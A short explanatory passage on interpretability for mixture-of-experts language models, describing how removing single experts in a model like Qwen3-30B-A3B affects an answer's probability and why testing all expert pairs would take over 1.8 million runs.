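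If removing expert 17 lowers the probability of "Paris" from 93% to 10%, the investigator can say that the answer depended on that expert, given everything else that ran. But the same may be true of many other experts, and of the attention step that brought in the information about France. If the probability stays at 93%, another expert may have made up for the loss. A model like Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 5 × 48 × 8 = 1,920 expert selections before the first word of the answer. Testing each one separately is feasible, but testing every pair would take more than 1.8 million runs.
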